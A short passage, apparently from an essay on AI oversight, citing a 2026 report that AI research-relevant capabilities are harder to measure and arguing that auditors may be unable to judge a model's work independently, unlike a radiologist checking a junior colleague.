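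More time would have solved only part of the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A senior radiologist can usually tell whether a junior colleague has misread a scan, but an auditor may not be able to follow a model's work well enough to mark it. In that case, she can't form her own judgement to record before she sees the machine's.
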